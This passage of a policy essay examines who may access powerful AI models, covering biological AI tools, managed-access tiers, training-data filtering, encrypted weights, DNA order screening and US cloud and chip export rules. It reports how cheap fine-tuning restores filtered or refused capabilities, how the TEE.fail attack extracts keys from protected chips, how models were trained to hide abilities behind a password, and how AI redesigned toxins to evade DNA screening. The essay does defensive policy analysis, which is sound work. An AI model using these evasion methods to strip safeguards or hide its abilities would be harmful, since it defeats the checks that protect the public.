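A government could reuse much of this age-checking system to limit access by profession. A device or digital wallet could pass on "licensed doctor" as easily as "16 or 17", without revealing the user's name. Companies could give unverified users a restricted version of the model by default, as OpenAI does when it can't tell someone's age, and ask for documents only from those who want more access. California treats a developer as knowing what the age signal contains, and a similar rule for professions would stop companies from ignoring a signal that a user isn't licensed.

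However, the signal needs a source. A wallet issuer could consult the licensing registers for doctors, nurses and pilots, but no register lists legitimate security researchers, so Anthropic had to piece together other evidence. Professional status is also less predictable than age. A person passes an age limit on a known date and stays past it, but a doctor can lose her licence at any time, so a professional credential would be as hard to withdraw in time as a software agent's token.

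A company can get a rough idea of users' ages from their faces and habits, so it can approve most adults quickly and examine only the doubtful cases. No similar signal distinguishes an honest virologist from a dishonest one, so every applicant would have to go through the slow check. The acceptable error rate is also much lower than for an age check. An age check that lets through three minors in a thousand still protects the other 997, because the danger is mainly to the child who gets in, but admitting three attackers in a thousand to a model that can write working exploits puts everyone else at risk.

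## Biological AI models and the problem of downloadable weights

Identity checks don't cover models that anyone can download. A dishonest virologist turned away by OpenAI or Anthropic could still download hundreds of specialised biological AI models, many of them from university groups that never learn who their users are.

These models learn from biological data much as a chatbot learns from text. A protein is a chain of amino acids whose order determines its shape and function. Meta trained ESM-2 by hiding amino acids in natural chains and having the model fill them in. Such a model can also estimate how a mutation will affect a protein, because a change it considers very unlikely often damages the protein's function. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shape a chain folds into. Evo 2, from the Arc Institute, a non-profit laboratory in California, works on DNA and can write new sequences.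 In 2025 researchers used models of the Evo family to design whole genomes for viruses that infect only bacteria, and some of the viruses worked in the laboratory.

Most of this research has nothing to do with weapons. Protein engineering and the design of small molecules, chiefly for drugs, account for nearly half of the models counted in Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*. The concern is about a few models that predict how a pathogen behaves. Vaccine designers want to know which mutations would make a virus deadlier or help it spread, so they can prepare. Carter and Butchello (2026) point out in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* that someone could use the same predictions to design a more harmful variant. That person would still need the laboratory skills to make it. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) quotes Steph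 Guerra, lead author of a report by the research institute RAND, as saying that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed".

### How many models there are, and how many are open

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, found 1,196 models in papers published since about September 2024. Only 3.2% of them, or about 38, have any documented safeguard, and more than half of those are general language models such as GPT-5.2. Among the specialised biological models, the share is 1.4%, or about 17. An earlier survey of 375 tools, cited in *Biological risk and the AI capability shift* (2026), found safeguards in 3%. Epoch AI used a language model to extract the data for all but 72 entries, and staff then checked every safeguard it had found. This check removed false reports of safeguards but would not catch any the language model had missed, so the true share may be somewhat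 higher.

Fewer biological models are fully downloadable than people often assume. About 58% come with the code needed to run them and 46% with their training data, but only 23% with their weights. For a small model this makes little difference, since anyone with the code and the data can train a copy. In October 2026, a team from the UK's AI Security Institute, Oxford and elsewhere trained a model of the ESM-2 type with three billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up its weights) on about 315 billion tokens, the units of data a model reads. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, that took

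$$6 \times (3 \times 10^{9}) \times (3.15 \times 10^{11}) \approx 5.7 \times 10^{21} \text{ operations.}$$

The run would cost about $19,000 at the prices that *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) used for a related estimate. The largest biological models need more than a hundred times as much computing, so withholding their weights is a real obstacle to copying them.

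The riskiest tools are more open than average. In 2025, RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, found 1,131 biological AI tools and assessed 57 of the most advanced. According to RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*, they rated 13 "Red", meaning high concern, and 15 "Amber", meaning they should be reviewed case by case. Several of the Red tools can predict mutations that might help a pandemic pathogen evade immunity. Zakaria (2026) reports in *Global Risk Index* that over 60% of the Red tools are open source, which would be at least eight of the 13.

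These ratings describe what a tool is built to do, how mature it is and how easily people can get it, but they do not measure how much it would help an attacker. *We need more empirical research on biological AI model safety* argues that hardly anyone has published such measurements, and that size is also a poor guide because larger biological models do not consistently do better than smaller ones. A regulator could use the RAND ratings to decide which tools to test first, but they are weak grounds for banning one.

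Regulators would also have to deal with many developers. The 57 leading tools come from 24 countries, and universities produce the vast majority of the models on Epoch AI's list. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* contrasts this with the handful of companies that make leading language models, and concludes that self-regulation is less likely to succeed in biology. Academics are expected to publish, and most scientific journals and many funders require them to share their data and tools so that others can check the results and build on them. About one in five models on the list were made by further training an existing model, which in 58 cases was ESM-2.

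### What the developer loses on release

As with any open-weight model, the developer of a published biological model cannot require users to log in, record what they do or withdraw copies. Maiwald and colleagues note that a few hundred steps of fine-tuning can restore what refusal training suppressed, at negligible cost. Many specialised biological models never had refusals, because they take a sequence and return a score or another sequence, and the user never states a purpose that the model could refuse.

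### Managed access

The most detailed plan for keeping the riskier tools off the open internet is by Carter and Butchello for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US non-profit. Drawing on interviews with people who develop, fund or study such tools, they propose four risk levels. Who may use a tool would depend on its level and on whether the user gets the whole model or only sends it requests through an API.

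| Risk level | Full model, with weights | API access, with oversight |
|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | The same, with a reason to use the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 4, high | The same, with a specific project that needs it | The same, with a reason to use the tool |

A level 1 tool might predict whether two proteins will bind. The example for level 2 is a general model trained on a huge range of proteins or genomes but not validated by experiment. A model trained on the genomes of high-risk pathogens, and validated with new laboratory data on what different variants do, would be at level 4. Many models that anyone can download today fit the level 2 description, so the plan would require registration for tools that biologists are used to downloading without it.

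The checks get stricter at each level. At level 2, the provider confirms an email address and an affiliation with a suitable institution. At level 3, it also calls the applicant or looks at a government identity document, and searches for publications or other signs of scientific work. At level 4, it asks for evidence of the project, such as a grant, and may contact a colleague who knows about it. These steps come from companies that make DNA to order, which often also ask for a biosafety officer's signature on their most sensitive orders. Such checks are easier in biology than in cybersecurity, because universities, funders and biosafety committees already keep records of who is working on what.

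Carter and Butchello propose that either the developer or a shared platform vet users. Platforms seem the more realistic choice for levels 3 and 4, because a university group whose doctoral students leave every few years would struggle to keep vetting people. The US national laboratories told Carter and Butchello that they had the computers, lawyers and staff for this work. But scientists abroad may not want to register with an American government body, and one interviewee said that some researchers fear being singled out for funding cuts or intimidation because of what they study.

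Someone also has to pay for computing, legal agreements and reviewers for as long as the tool is in use. A download costs its developer almost nothing by comparison. Carter and Butchello ask research funders to cover hosting for developers who follow the rules, and to finance new platforms. That is sensible because funders' own rules are among those that now push scientists towards open release, and funders could change those rules at the same time as they provide the money.

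Parts of the plan already exist. Google DeepMind lets anyone use AlphaFold 3 online but gives the weights only to users who show an academic or other non-commercial affiliation. The vaccine coalition CEPI plans tiered access to its own data and tools. In February 2026 NTI said it would define the risk tiers more clearly and work on a platform to demonstrate the idea. All of this is voluntary, and it depends on users not sharing their copies. Licences at the two upper levels would forbid sharing, but the leak of Meta's LLaMA suggests that a licence does little to prevent it once enough people have the file.

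### Leaving viruses out of the training data

A developer that intends to publish the weights anyway can try to keep the model from learning the dangerous capability. The Arc Institute trained Evo 2 without the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which are organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including humans, other animals and plants. The first tests were encouraging, because Evo 2 was poor at predicting the effects of mutations in human viruses.

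Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, tested whether further training would undo the exclusion of certain viruses from Evo 2's training data. They fine-tuned the seven-billion-parameter version on some of the excluded viruses and held others back for the test. When the held-back virus was another species in the same genus as those in the new training set, Evo 2 needed less than an hour of training on one data-centre chip to model its genome as well as it modelled harmless DNA of a kind it had seen in its original training. The method worked far less well with more distant relatives. In one family of viruses, 1,000 steps of training closed only part of the gap with harmless DNA, and in another, 2,000 steps made no significant difference.

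They also tested predictions of how mutations affect viral proteins. The score was a rank correlation, which is 1 when a model puts the mutations in exactly the order found in the laboratory and 0 when its order is no better than chance. About 29 chip-hours of fine-tuning raised Evo 2 from 0.034 to 0.164, close to ESM-2, whose developers had filtered nothing. The fine-tuning therefore recovered most of the performance that the exclusion had removed, but a correlation of 0.164 is still poor. Wei and colleagues got comparable results without changing the model, by using a few thousand laboratory measurements to fit a simple statistical formula to its internal signals. The model apparently contained some of the relevant information despite the filter.

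One weakness of the test is that nobody has an unfiltered Evo 2 to compare with. Maiwald and colleagues avoided this problem by training their own models from scratch. They used ESM-2's design at five sizes, from eight million to three billion parameters, and trained versions on filtered and unfiltered data. The narrowest filter removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans. The broadest removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, 4.8% of the data.

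The filter worked as intended. From the smallest model to the largest, rank correlation on viral mutations rose by 0.196 without the filter and by only 0.071 with it. On non-viral proteins it rose by 0.232 without the filter and 0.231 with it, so biologists who don't study viruses lost almost nothing. But much of the effect came from a single family of viruses. At the largest size, that family was the only one for which the team could be confident that the filter had made mutation prediction any worse.

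Then they fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing proteins. Restoring the largest model took the most computing, between 14 and 24 billion billion operations, or $47 to $79 of chip time. That is less than half a percent of the computing used to train the model. Fine-tuning only on laboratory results for non-viral proteins, which the filter had not excluded, closed 63% of the gap in predicting viral mutations. The computing needed for recovery rose steeply with model size, so filtering might be harder to undo in much larger models. But most biological models are small, and nobody has yet tested whether the trend continues.

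The team trained each version only once and used one model design. They did not count the work of finding suitable sequences, which is easy for proteins because most of the data is public. Their tests measure skill with viral proteins in general, and no benchmark yet connects such a score to an ability to cause harm.

Both experiments suggest that limiting access to data would work better than limiting access to the published model. In the first, training on one genus helped little with another. In the second, filtering out one group of viruses mostly affected performance on that group, and data on the other families did not make up for the missing ones. Someone who wants to restore a missing ability therefore needs data on fairly close relatives of the virus in question. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) sets NTI's plan beside an article in *Science* that proposes governing biological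 data. It is too late to restrict sequences that have been in public databases for years. New laboratory measurements of what particular mutations do are scarcer and more informative, and a laboratory can restrict them before anyone else has a copy.

### The Deep Ignorance experiment

Developers of general language models can filter text in the same way. The best-known test is *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text filtered to remove documents that might help with biological threats. They used a list of suspicious terms to find candidate documents, then a classifier to select which of those to remove. This kept the extra computation below 1% of that used for the training run.

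The filtered models knew less about biological threats and did about as well as the unfiltered ones on other subjects. The team then attacked them by fine-tuning on the kind of text it had removed. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps and roughly 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as models protected by other methods. Refusal training and attempts to make a finished model "unlearn" something leave much of the knowledge in place, and fine-tuning brings it back, whereas a filtered model has to learn the material for the first time.

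The protection looks much weaker when measured in money. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one such attack takes about ten hours on a single high-end chip and costs around $50, provided the attacker already has a suitable collection of documents and knows how to fine-tune a model. Gathering the documents may well be harder than paying for the chip. The filter would probably stop someone who just downloads a model and asks it questions, but it would not stop a competent team.

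O'Brien and colleagues also found that their filtered models could use dangerous information placed in the prompt, as happens when a model has a search tool. A developer could block this on its own servers, but a user with the weights can connect any search tool. The models they tested were far smaller than today's best models, which reason much better and might work out some of what the filter removed. Filtering also withholds information from legitimate users, such as vaccine researchers, because it applies to everyone.

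One technique would spare a developer the expense of training separate public and restricted models. It concentrates the sensitive knowledge in a small part of the model during training. The developer can then remove that part before publishing the weights and keep the complete version for trusted users. Researchers have tested the technique on language models with up to five billion parameters. The complete version would have to stay on a server, because a single leak of its weights would release the knowledge removed from the public version.

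### Weights that need a key

Several proposals would let users hold the weights without being able to use them freely. The most promising relies on a protected area inside a chip, which even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read. It would work roughly as follows:

1. The developer encrypts the weights, so that copying the file gains nobody anything.
2. The user's chip sends the developer a signed statement of which chip it is and what software it is running.
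3. The developer checks the statement and the user's credential, and sends a key that only the protected area can read.
4. The model runs there until the key expires. The approved software can keep a log or refuse certain inputs.

This would restore most of the control that developers lose through open release. They could again require a login, and could end someone's access by not renewing the key. Nvidia has sold data-centre chips with such a protected mode for several years, and cloud companies offer it to customers who don't want the cloud's own staff to see their data. Carter and Butchello suggest a similar arrangement for high-risk tools, in which approved users work with the weights on a protected server but can't download anything.

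Hardware protection is harder to rely on when the user owns the machine and has time to take it apart. In October 2025, American researchers demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail, which used equipment costing less than $1,000, attached to a server's memory, to extract secret keys from the protected areas of current Intel and AMD processors. They could also use these keys to forge the statements on which Nvidia's protected mode relies. The attack needs physical access, so it is a much greater concern in a laboratory that the developer has never visited than in a guarded data centre. Many biological models are also small enough to run on ordinary graphics cards, which lack the protected mode.

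A software lock that consists only of training is weaker, because further training can remove it, just as it can remove a trained refusal. In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues trained language models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password, to study whether testers could find hidden abilities. Training on a few good worked examples was often enough to bring the ability back without the password.

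### Closed models for life scientists

OpenAI and Anthropic avoid these problems by keeping their weights private, and they can give a virologist more access than they give the public. In August 2025, OpenAI announced a Life Science Research Special Access Program for institutions alongside GPT-5. OpenAI said it would consider the benefit of the work and the applicant's biosafety and security controls. Approved users would get detailed answers to dual-use questions, whose answers could serve both medicine and misuse, but requests connected with weapons would stay blocked.

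When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it put stricter classifiers on questions about biological weapons and allowed exemptions for vetted customers whose legitimate work the classifiers would obstruct. A hospital already in Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program would need a separate exemption for its virologists.

Both arrangements rely on the institution to vouch for the scientist. OpenAI presented its arrangement as a named programme with some stated criteria, whereas Anthropic described exceptions to a filter. Both companies' 2025 descriptions were far less detailed than Anthropic's later cybersecurity rules. Such rules would be easier to write for biology than for cybersecurity. In the United States, for instance, a company could ask whether a laboratory is registered to handle dangerous pathogens and whether the FBI has cleared the applicant. Most virologists don't work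 with those pathogens, however, so registration could be one of several accepted proofs but not a requirement.

Epoch AI found access restrictions in 62% of leading language models with safeguards, and filters on requests or answers in 95%. Among specialised biological models with safeguards, only 6%, or about one model, have such filters. This difference matters more as people start to use the two kinds of model together. Zakaria warns that connecting biological tools to a general AI system that can plan and write code could lower the skill needed to misuse them. According to *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, such systems may also help users rebuild functions that a tool's developer has restricted or filtered out. A closed general model is then the easier place to intervene, since its developer can block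 such help.

### The case for open release

Scientists have good reasons to want the weights themselves. A reviewer can't properly check a claim about a model if the developer may change or withdraw the model before the check is finished. A group working on a rare disease may need to retrain the model on its own data, and may not be allowed to send patients' data to someone else's server. Downloading is free, and a small model will run on equipment a laboratory already owns. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) credits open models with breakthrough research and wider access to powerful tools, but accepts that nobody can contain the models after release.

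Vetting is also unfair because, as Carter and Butchello's interviewees warned, measures of legitimacy favour rich, established institutions. A researcher at Oxford has an institutional email address, a list of publications and colleagues the reviewer has heard of, while an equally competent researcher at a new institute in Malawi may have none of these. One interviewee therefore wanted a person to read each application, which would make the process fairer but more expensive.

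Carter and Butchello reply that downloadable weights can still be hard to use, because they require programming skill and, for larger models, expensive computers. A free hosted service with a simple interface could reach more scientists in poor countries than a download does. This argument is convincing for people who only want predictions. It is less convincing for those who want to retrain the model, although some hosted services allow that too, and it assumes that somebody keeps paying for the service. Reviewers could get full access under an agreement, as long as journals accept that as open enough.

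The strongest argument for withholding weights is that release is permanent. A developer that keeps a model behind an API can still publish the weights a year later if tests show that it is harmless, but one that publishes first cannot recall them if it later learns of a danger. This supports delaying the release of tools that are both advanced and concerned with pathogens, of which there are a few dozen at most on RAND's figures. For the other thousand or so, the benefits of openness are clear and the danger is mostly hypothetical.

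### How long a limit on a closed model can last

A limit on who may use a closed model matters only until an open one can do the same things. Maiwald and colleagues expect open-weight models to spread the dual-use abilities of leading models a few months after those abilities appear. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models lagged leading models on general benchmarks by about three months on average. Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight rival to Fable 5, about five weeks after Fable 5 came out.

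General benchmarks probably understate the lag for the most sensitive abilities, because closed developers hold some models back and companies can tune their models to do well on well-known tests. In June, Anthropic forecast that many other companies would match Mythos in six to 12 months, but that forecast also covers models without public weights. A regulator planning to limit a closed model should therefore expect to have between a few months and a year before other models match it. That is long enough for vaccine developers or DNA companies to prepare for a specific new ability if they start at once, but a licensing scheme that takes two years to set up would come too late.

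Among specialised biological tools, open models often don't lag behind closed ones, because the best tool is open. When a company does withhold a tool, academics may reproduce it quickly. Google DeepMind described AlphaFold 3 in May 2024 without releasing its code or weights. By November, a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had published Boltz-1, a free model that was about as accurate in its makers' tests.

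### Screening orders for DNA

A biological design on a computer harms nobody until someone makes it, and most laboratories buy the DNA they need from specialised companies. When a company screens orders, it compares each one with known sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins. If it finds a match, it asks who the customer is and what the DNA is for. Screening works whichever AI model produced the design, and even if none did. Harvard's Belfer Center attributes the risk to the combination of AI models, biological data and manufacturing, so controlling manufacturing still helps when the models and data can no longer be controlled.

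AI can weaken this check as well. Microsoft researchers showed in *Science* in 2025 that AI tools could redesign the sequences of harmful proteins so that screening software missed some of them. Before publishing, they worked with screening companies on fixes. They also put the sensitive data and code under managed access, run by an international biosecurity organisation. This shows that a leading journal will accept such an arrangement when researchers make the case for it.

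The laws on screening DNA orders are weaker than the screening technique. In 2024 the White House issued a framework under which federally funded scientists were to buy synthetic DNA only from companies that screen orders, which put a duty on those buyers but none on sellers. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. British guidance from 2024 is voluntary. The European Commission proposed compulsory screening in December 2025 as part of a biotechnology act, and early in 2026 Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill that would require American sellers to screen. Many large companies already screen at their own expense, which puts them at a disadvantage against competitors that don't. A legal duty would end that disadvantage within a country's borders. It would also have to cover makers of benchtop machines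 that print DNA, since a laboratory that owns one doesn't need to place an order.

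## Identity checks on customers who rent computing power

The best open-weight models need machines that few people own, so most people who download one would have to rent a machine to run it. The company that rents it out could check its customers, much as companies that sell synthetic DNA do. This check doesn't depend on the model's developer, who may have lost control of the weights by publishing them.

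In the usual proposal, a cloud provider would identify every customer who rents more than a set amount of computing power, tell the government when one of them trains a very large model, and refuse customers on an official list. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) made a detailed early case for this in *Governing Through the Cloud*. They worried that regulators knew about leading AI companies mostly from those companies' own reports. Many developers rent computing power because a data centre with tens of thousands of AI chips costs so much to build. The owner of the chips could therefore give regulators a second source of information. Governments already rely on airlines to verify passengers' identities and keep some from boarding, and on banks to keep records and stop suspicious payments.

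Heim and colleagues gave providers four jobs: protecting models from theft, recording how much computing power each customer uses, verifying who customers are and some of what they do, and cutting off those who break the rules. They thought providers could do much of this with information they already collect. To bill a customer, a provider has to know how many chips the customer used and for how long. It could probably also tell training from other work. But it can't find out what data a customer trained on, or whether the customer ran a particular safety test, without seeing the customer's code and data.

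The check is least independent for the leading AI developers, some of which own their data centres while others have close partnerships with a cloud company. Heim and colleagues wanted a company's use of its own chips to count too, so that it couldn't avoid the duty by claiming to have no customers. But the government would then again rely on an AI company's report about itself.

### Why a limit on training misses people who run models

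Regulators usually set the threshold as a number of arithmetic operations. The US order on AI of October 2023 set it at $10^{26}$ operations for training one model, and the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than $10^{25}$ poses systemic risk. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, who want governments to be able to pause AI development, defend such thresholds in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) as objective and usable before a model exists. Tests of dangerous abilities require an existing model, and they miss dangers that nobody thought of.

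A good data-centre chip of the Nvidia H100 generation performs about $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations a second in training. A run at the American threshold would therefore take

$$\frac{10^{26}}{4 \times 10^{14}} = 2.5 \times 10^{11} \text{ chip-seconds} \approx 69 \text{ million chip-hours.}$$

To finish in 100 days, the customer would need about 29,000 chips. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, the bill would be about $140 million. The provider would notice without special monitoring, because it would have to set aside whole halls of machines, connect them and arrange tens of megawatts of electricity.

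Running a finished model takes far less. If a model has one trillion parameters and each takes up half a byte, the weights need

$$10^{12} \times 0.5 \text{ bytes} = 500 \text{ gigabytes.}$$

A server with eight 141-gigabyte chips has 1,128 gigabytes of memory, which leaves more than 600 for the working memory the model needs to answer. At the same assumed price, the server costs $16 an hour. Even if it ran continuously for a year at the training rate, it would perform only about $10^{23}$ operations, a thousandth of the American threshold.

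A threshold that covers the training run therefore misses the server, and it also misses most people who remove a downloaded model's safeguards by fine-tuning. A government could lower the threshold enough to cover a single server, but providers would then have to identify film studios, university laboratories and many small companies that rent the same kind of server. A threshold in between would cover customers who run a model for many people or agents at once, but would miss a small group that wants one copy to help it write malware.

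Any fixed threshold also goes out of date, because developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with fewer operations. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI estimated that the number of operations needed to train a language model to a given level of performance was halving about every eight months. If that rate continued for two years, a model that now takes $10^{26}$ operations would take an eighth as many, and about 3,600 chips could train it in 100 days. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel regularly revise the threshold, using tests of models' abilities to decide how far to lower it. The European Commission can already change the EU's figure without putting a new law through the full Parliament. But each time a threshold is lowered, the checks cover more customers who are doing nothing unusual.

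### The rule that Commerce proposed in 2024

The American attempt to check cloud customers' identities began as a measure against foreign hackers, who had been renting American servers under false names and abandoning them before investigators could trace them. On 19 January 2021, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to make US cloud providers verify the identity of their foreign customers. President Biden's 2023 order on AI added reporting on foreign customers who train very large models and extended the identity checks to foreign resellers of American cloud services.

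Commerce combined the two orders in a rule it proposed on 29 January 2024. Each provider would have had to keep a written procedure for identifying customers who were foreign or had foreign beneficial owners. The provider would have collected each foreign customer's name, address, payment details, email address, telephone number and IP addresses, verified the customer's identity, and certified the procedure to Commerce every year. If a foreign customer trained a model large enough to be useful for cyberattacks, the provider would have had 15 days to report it. Commerce could also have banned or limited accounts from particular countries or for particular people.

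The identity check applied however little computing power a customer rented, even on a free trial. That made sense for catching hackers, who need only a cheap server, but it meant checking a huge number of customers who could never train a large model. Commerce could exempt a provider from the identity rules if it ran a good enough programme against abuse of its services. American customers did not have to go through the full check, so foreign customers had a reason to pose as American. Heim and colleagues wanted to extend the records to domestic customers, but only those using computing power on the scale of leading AI developers.

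The threshold for training reports also had a gap. Until Commerce set other conditions, the 2023 order required providers to report a training run only if it used $10^{26}$ operations and ran on a single cluster capable of $10^{20}$ operations a second. An H100 peaks at about $10^{15}$ operations a second at the numerical precision common in training, so meeting the second condition takes about 100,000 chips. On that reading, the provider would not have had to report the 29,000-chip run above, because it would have met the first condition but not the second.

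Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, which removed the basis for requiring training reports. He left his own 2021 order in place, so Commerce could still have finished the rule on identity checks. It apparently never issued a final rule on either.

### The short life of a control on model weights

A week before Trump took office, the Biden administration had tried another approach. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework* (2025) announced controls on advanced chips and on the weights of certain closed models. Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025) explains that a company would have needed a licence to export the weights of any closed model trained with $10^{26}$ operations or more. Unless an exception applied, officials would normally have approved exports to 18 friendly countries and refused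 exports to other countries.

The rule controlled who could hold a copy of a model's weights, but a user abroad could still have sent questions to a model on an American server, as Fable 5's foreign users did until June 2026. The rule also left out open-weight models. According to *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, export rules generally don't cover software that anyone may freely obtain and pass on. A developer could therefore have avoided the control by publishing a model's weights, even though publishing spreads them more widely than any other kind of release.

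Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. Two days before that, BIS announced that it would withdraw the rule and told its staff not to enforce it, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. The research company Kharon quotes the bureau as complaining that the rule "would have stifled American innovation" and had downgraded dozens of countries to "second-tier status". These complaints were mainly about the chip limits. The withdrawal also covered the control on model weights, though officials didn't formally delete it until November 2026, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes. It was therefore still in the regulations, but unenforced, when Lutnick used other powers against Anthropic.

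### The Remote Access Security Act

The US Commerce Department had long treated rented computing power, like remotely used software, as outside its export rules, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that couldn't lawfully buy an advanced chip could therefore rent one in Malaysia.

The Remote Access Security Act, which was already pending when Commerce acted against Anthropic, would let BIS require licences for remote use and punish violations, as it does with exports. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) reports that the House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, and that two Republicans and two Democrats sponsor the Senate version. The Senate had still not passed the bill by 17 November, according to ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble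 Over China's Access To AI Chips*.

Unfinished bills lapse when a new Congress meets in January. Supporters could try to attach this one to the annual defence bill, but Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) describes the defence bill's future as uncertain, with little time left and Democrats about to take control of both chambers. Even if the Act passes, it will only authorise BIS to act, and BIS would still have to write a rule telling providers which customers to identify and how.

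### Customer checks as a condition of buying chips

Without the Act, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has attached customer checks to the sale of chips, which it clearly has the authority to control. In January 2026, its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* ended the presumption that officials would refuse to license certain chips for China and Macau. Officials now judge each application separately, and buyers must check their own customers to prevent unauthorised remote use.

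The much broader November rule covers data centres in every foreign country. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that BIS described it as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. The rule took effect on 19 November, and BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027.

Under this rule, a company needs a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre if it knows that the centre gives, or will give, a large amount of computing power to companies based in or owned from China, Macau, Russia, Iran or 19 other countries. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (National Law Review, 2026) calculates that this is 758 H100 or H200 chips, or 95 eight-chip servers. The limit covers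 linked data centres together, so a provider can't avoid it just by spreading a customer's work over several buildings.

At the rate used above, 758 chips would need more than ten years to perform $10^{26}$ operations, so the threshold is low enough to catch training runs far smaller than the largest. But a Chinese company that stays just under the threshold can still rent 94 servers, each running its own copy of a trillion-parameter model.

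A chip supplier must check the data centre it sells to and ask how that data centre checks its own customers, including whether anyone in the listed countries directly or indirectly owns or controls them. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that suppliers should keep these records, and that a data centre needs permission if it later starts serving restricted customers above the threshold. If the data centre can't or won't answer, BIS will presume that the supplier knew of a forbidden use unless the supplier resolves the doubt. Data centres therefore have a good reason to check their customers, since those that don't may struggle to buy chips. Centres that already serve restricted customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

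The rule also covers work done on behalf of someone else. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), a permitted customer may need a licence to use the chips to train or supply models for a restricted company. A supplier in Taiwan might therefore need to know what a Singapore software firm, two contracts away, is doing for a client in Shanghai. It would be relying on what each company in the chain said about its own customer.

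BIS says a 2023 rule already required a licence if a restricted company was the main user of a foreign data centre, meaning it took more than half the computing power. This test catches different customers from the new threshold. A company that rents 600 of the 1,000 H100 chips in a small data centre is below the threshold but takes more than half the capacity, while one that rents 4,000 of 10,000 is well above the threshold but takes less than half. ABP Live, citing CNBC, reports that Nvidia has told customers it won't sell to anyone who rents more than half their chips to Chinese companies.

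WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) questions whether BIS has the authority for all of this, because the bureau had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new law. BIS has a stronger legal case for restricting a chip sale because of what the buyer will do with the chip than for requiring a licence from a foreign company that already owns the chips and is only taking on a new customer.

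### Why there is still no general duty

| Measure | Customers covered | Threshold | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 proposal | Foreign customers of US providers and their resellers | None for identity checks; $10^{26}$ operations for training reports | Apparently never final |
| 2025 weight control | Foreign recipients of closed weights | $10^{26}$ operations in training | Never enforced, deleted in November 2026 |
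| Remote Access Security Act | Foreign users of controlled technology | Left to Commerce | Not through the Senate by 17 November 2026 |
| November 2026 rule | Companies based in or owned from listed countries | About 758 H100 chips | In force since 19 November 2026 |

None of these requires every large customer to identify itself. The November rule doesn't apply to data centres in the United States, because chips installed there haven't been exported. A Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary that wants to rent 5,000 chips may therefore face a stricter check in Johor than in Virginia. The 2024 proposal, by contrast, would have required checks on foreign customers of American providers but would not have covered independent foreign providers.

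Part of the explanation is legal. Presidents built these measures on emergency powers and export law, which are mainly about foreigners, so neither fits an American start-up renting chips in Texas. The 2023 order made AI developers report on their own training under a separate Korean War-era law, the Defense Production Act. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* notes that officials had mostly used that power for one-off surveys of an industry, and concludes that comprehensive oversight would almost certainly need new legislation. The other part is political. Politicians in Washington have agreed much more readily on keeping computing power from China than on monitoring what Americans do with it, and a later president can revoke a duty that rests on a president's order.

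### How customers get around the checks

The most common route has been through a company in a third country. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became regular top-ten importers of advanced US chips after Washington tightened its controls on China, according to National Law Review, and data centres there rented much of the capacity to Chinese customers. These rentals were apparently legal, at least as officials then enforced the rules. The November rule now requires a licence for most chip shipments to those four countries and Brazil. Buyers with American headquarters or parent companies are exempt if the supplier reports to BIS every month.

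Chinese companies could also get advanced chips through subsidiaries abroad. In 2026, the US Commerce Department issued guidance saying it would require licences for advanced chips going to Chinese-headquartered companies, wherever they were. According to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*, the department had left this gap open for about a year, and nobody has established how many chips were shipped that way. The guidance didn't require data centres to switch those chips off.

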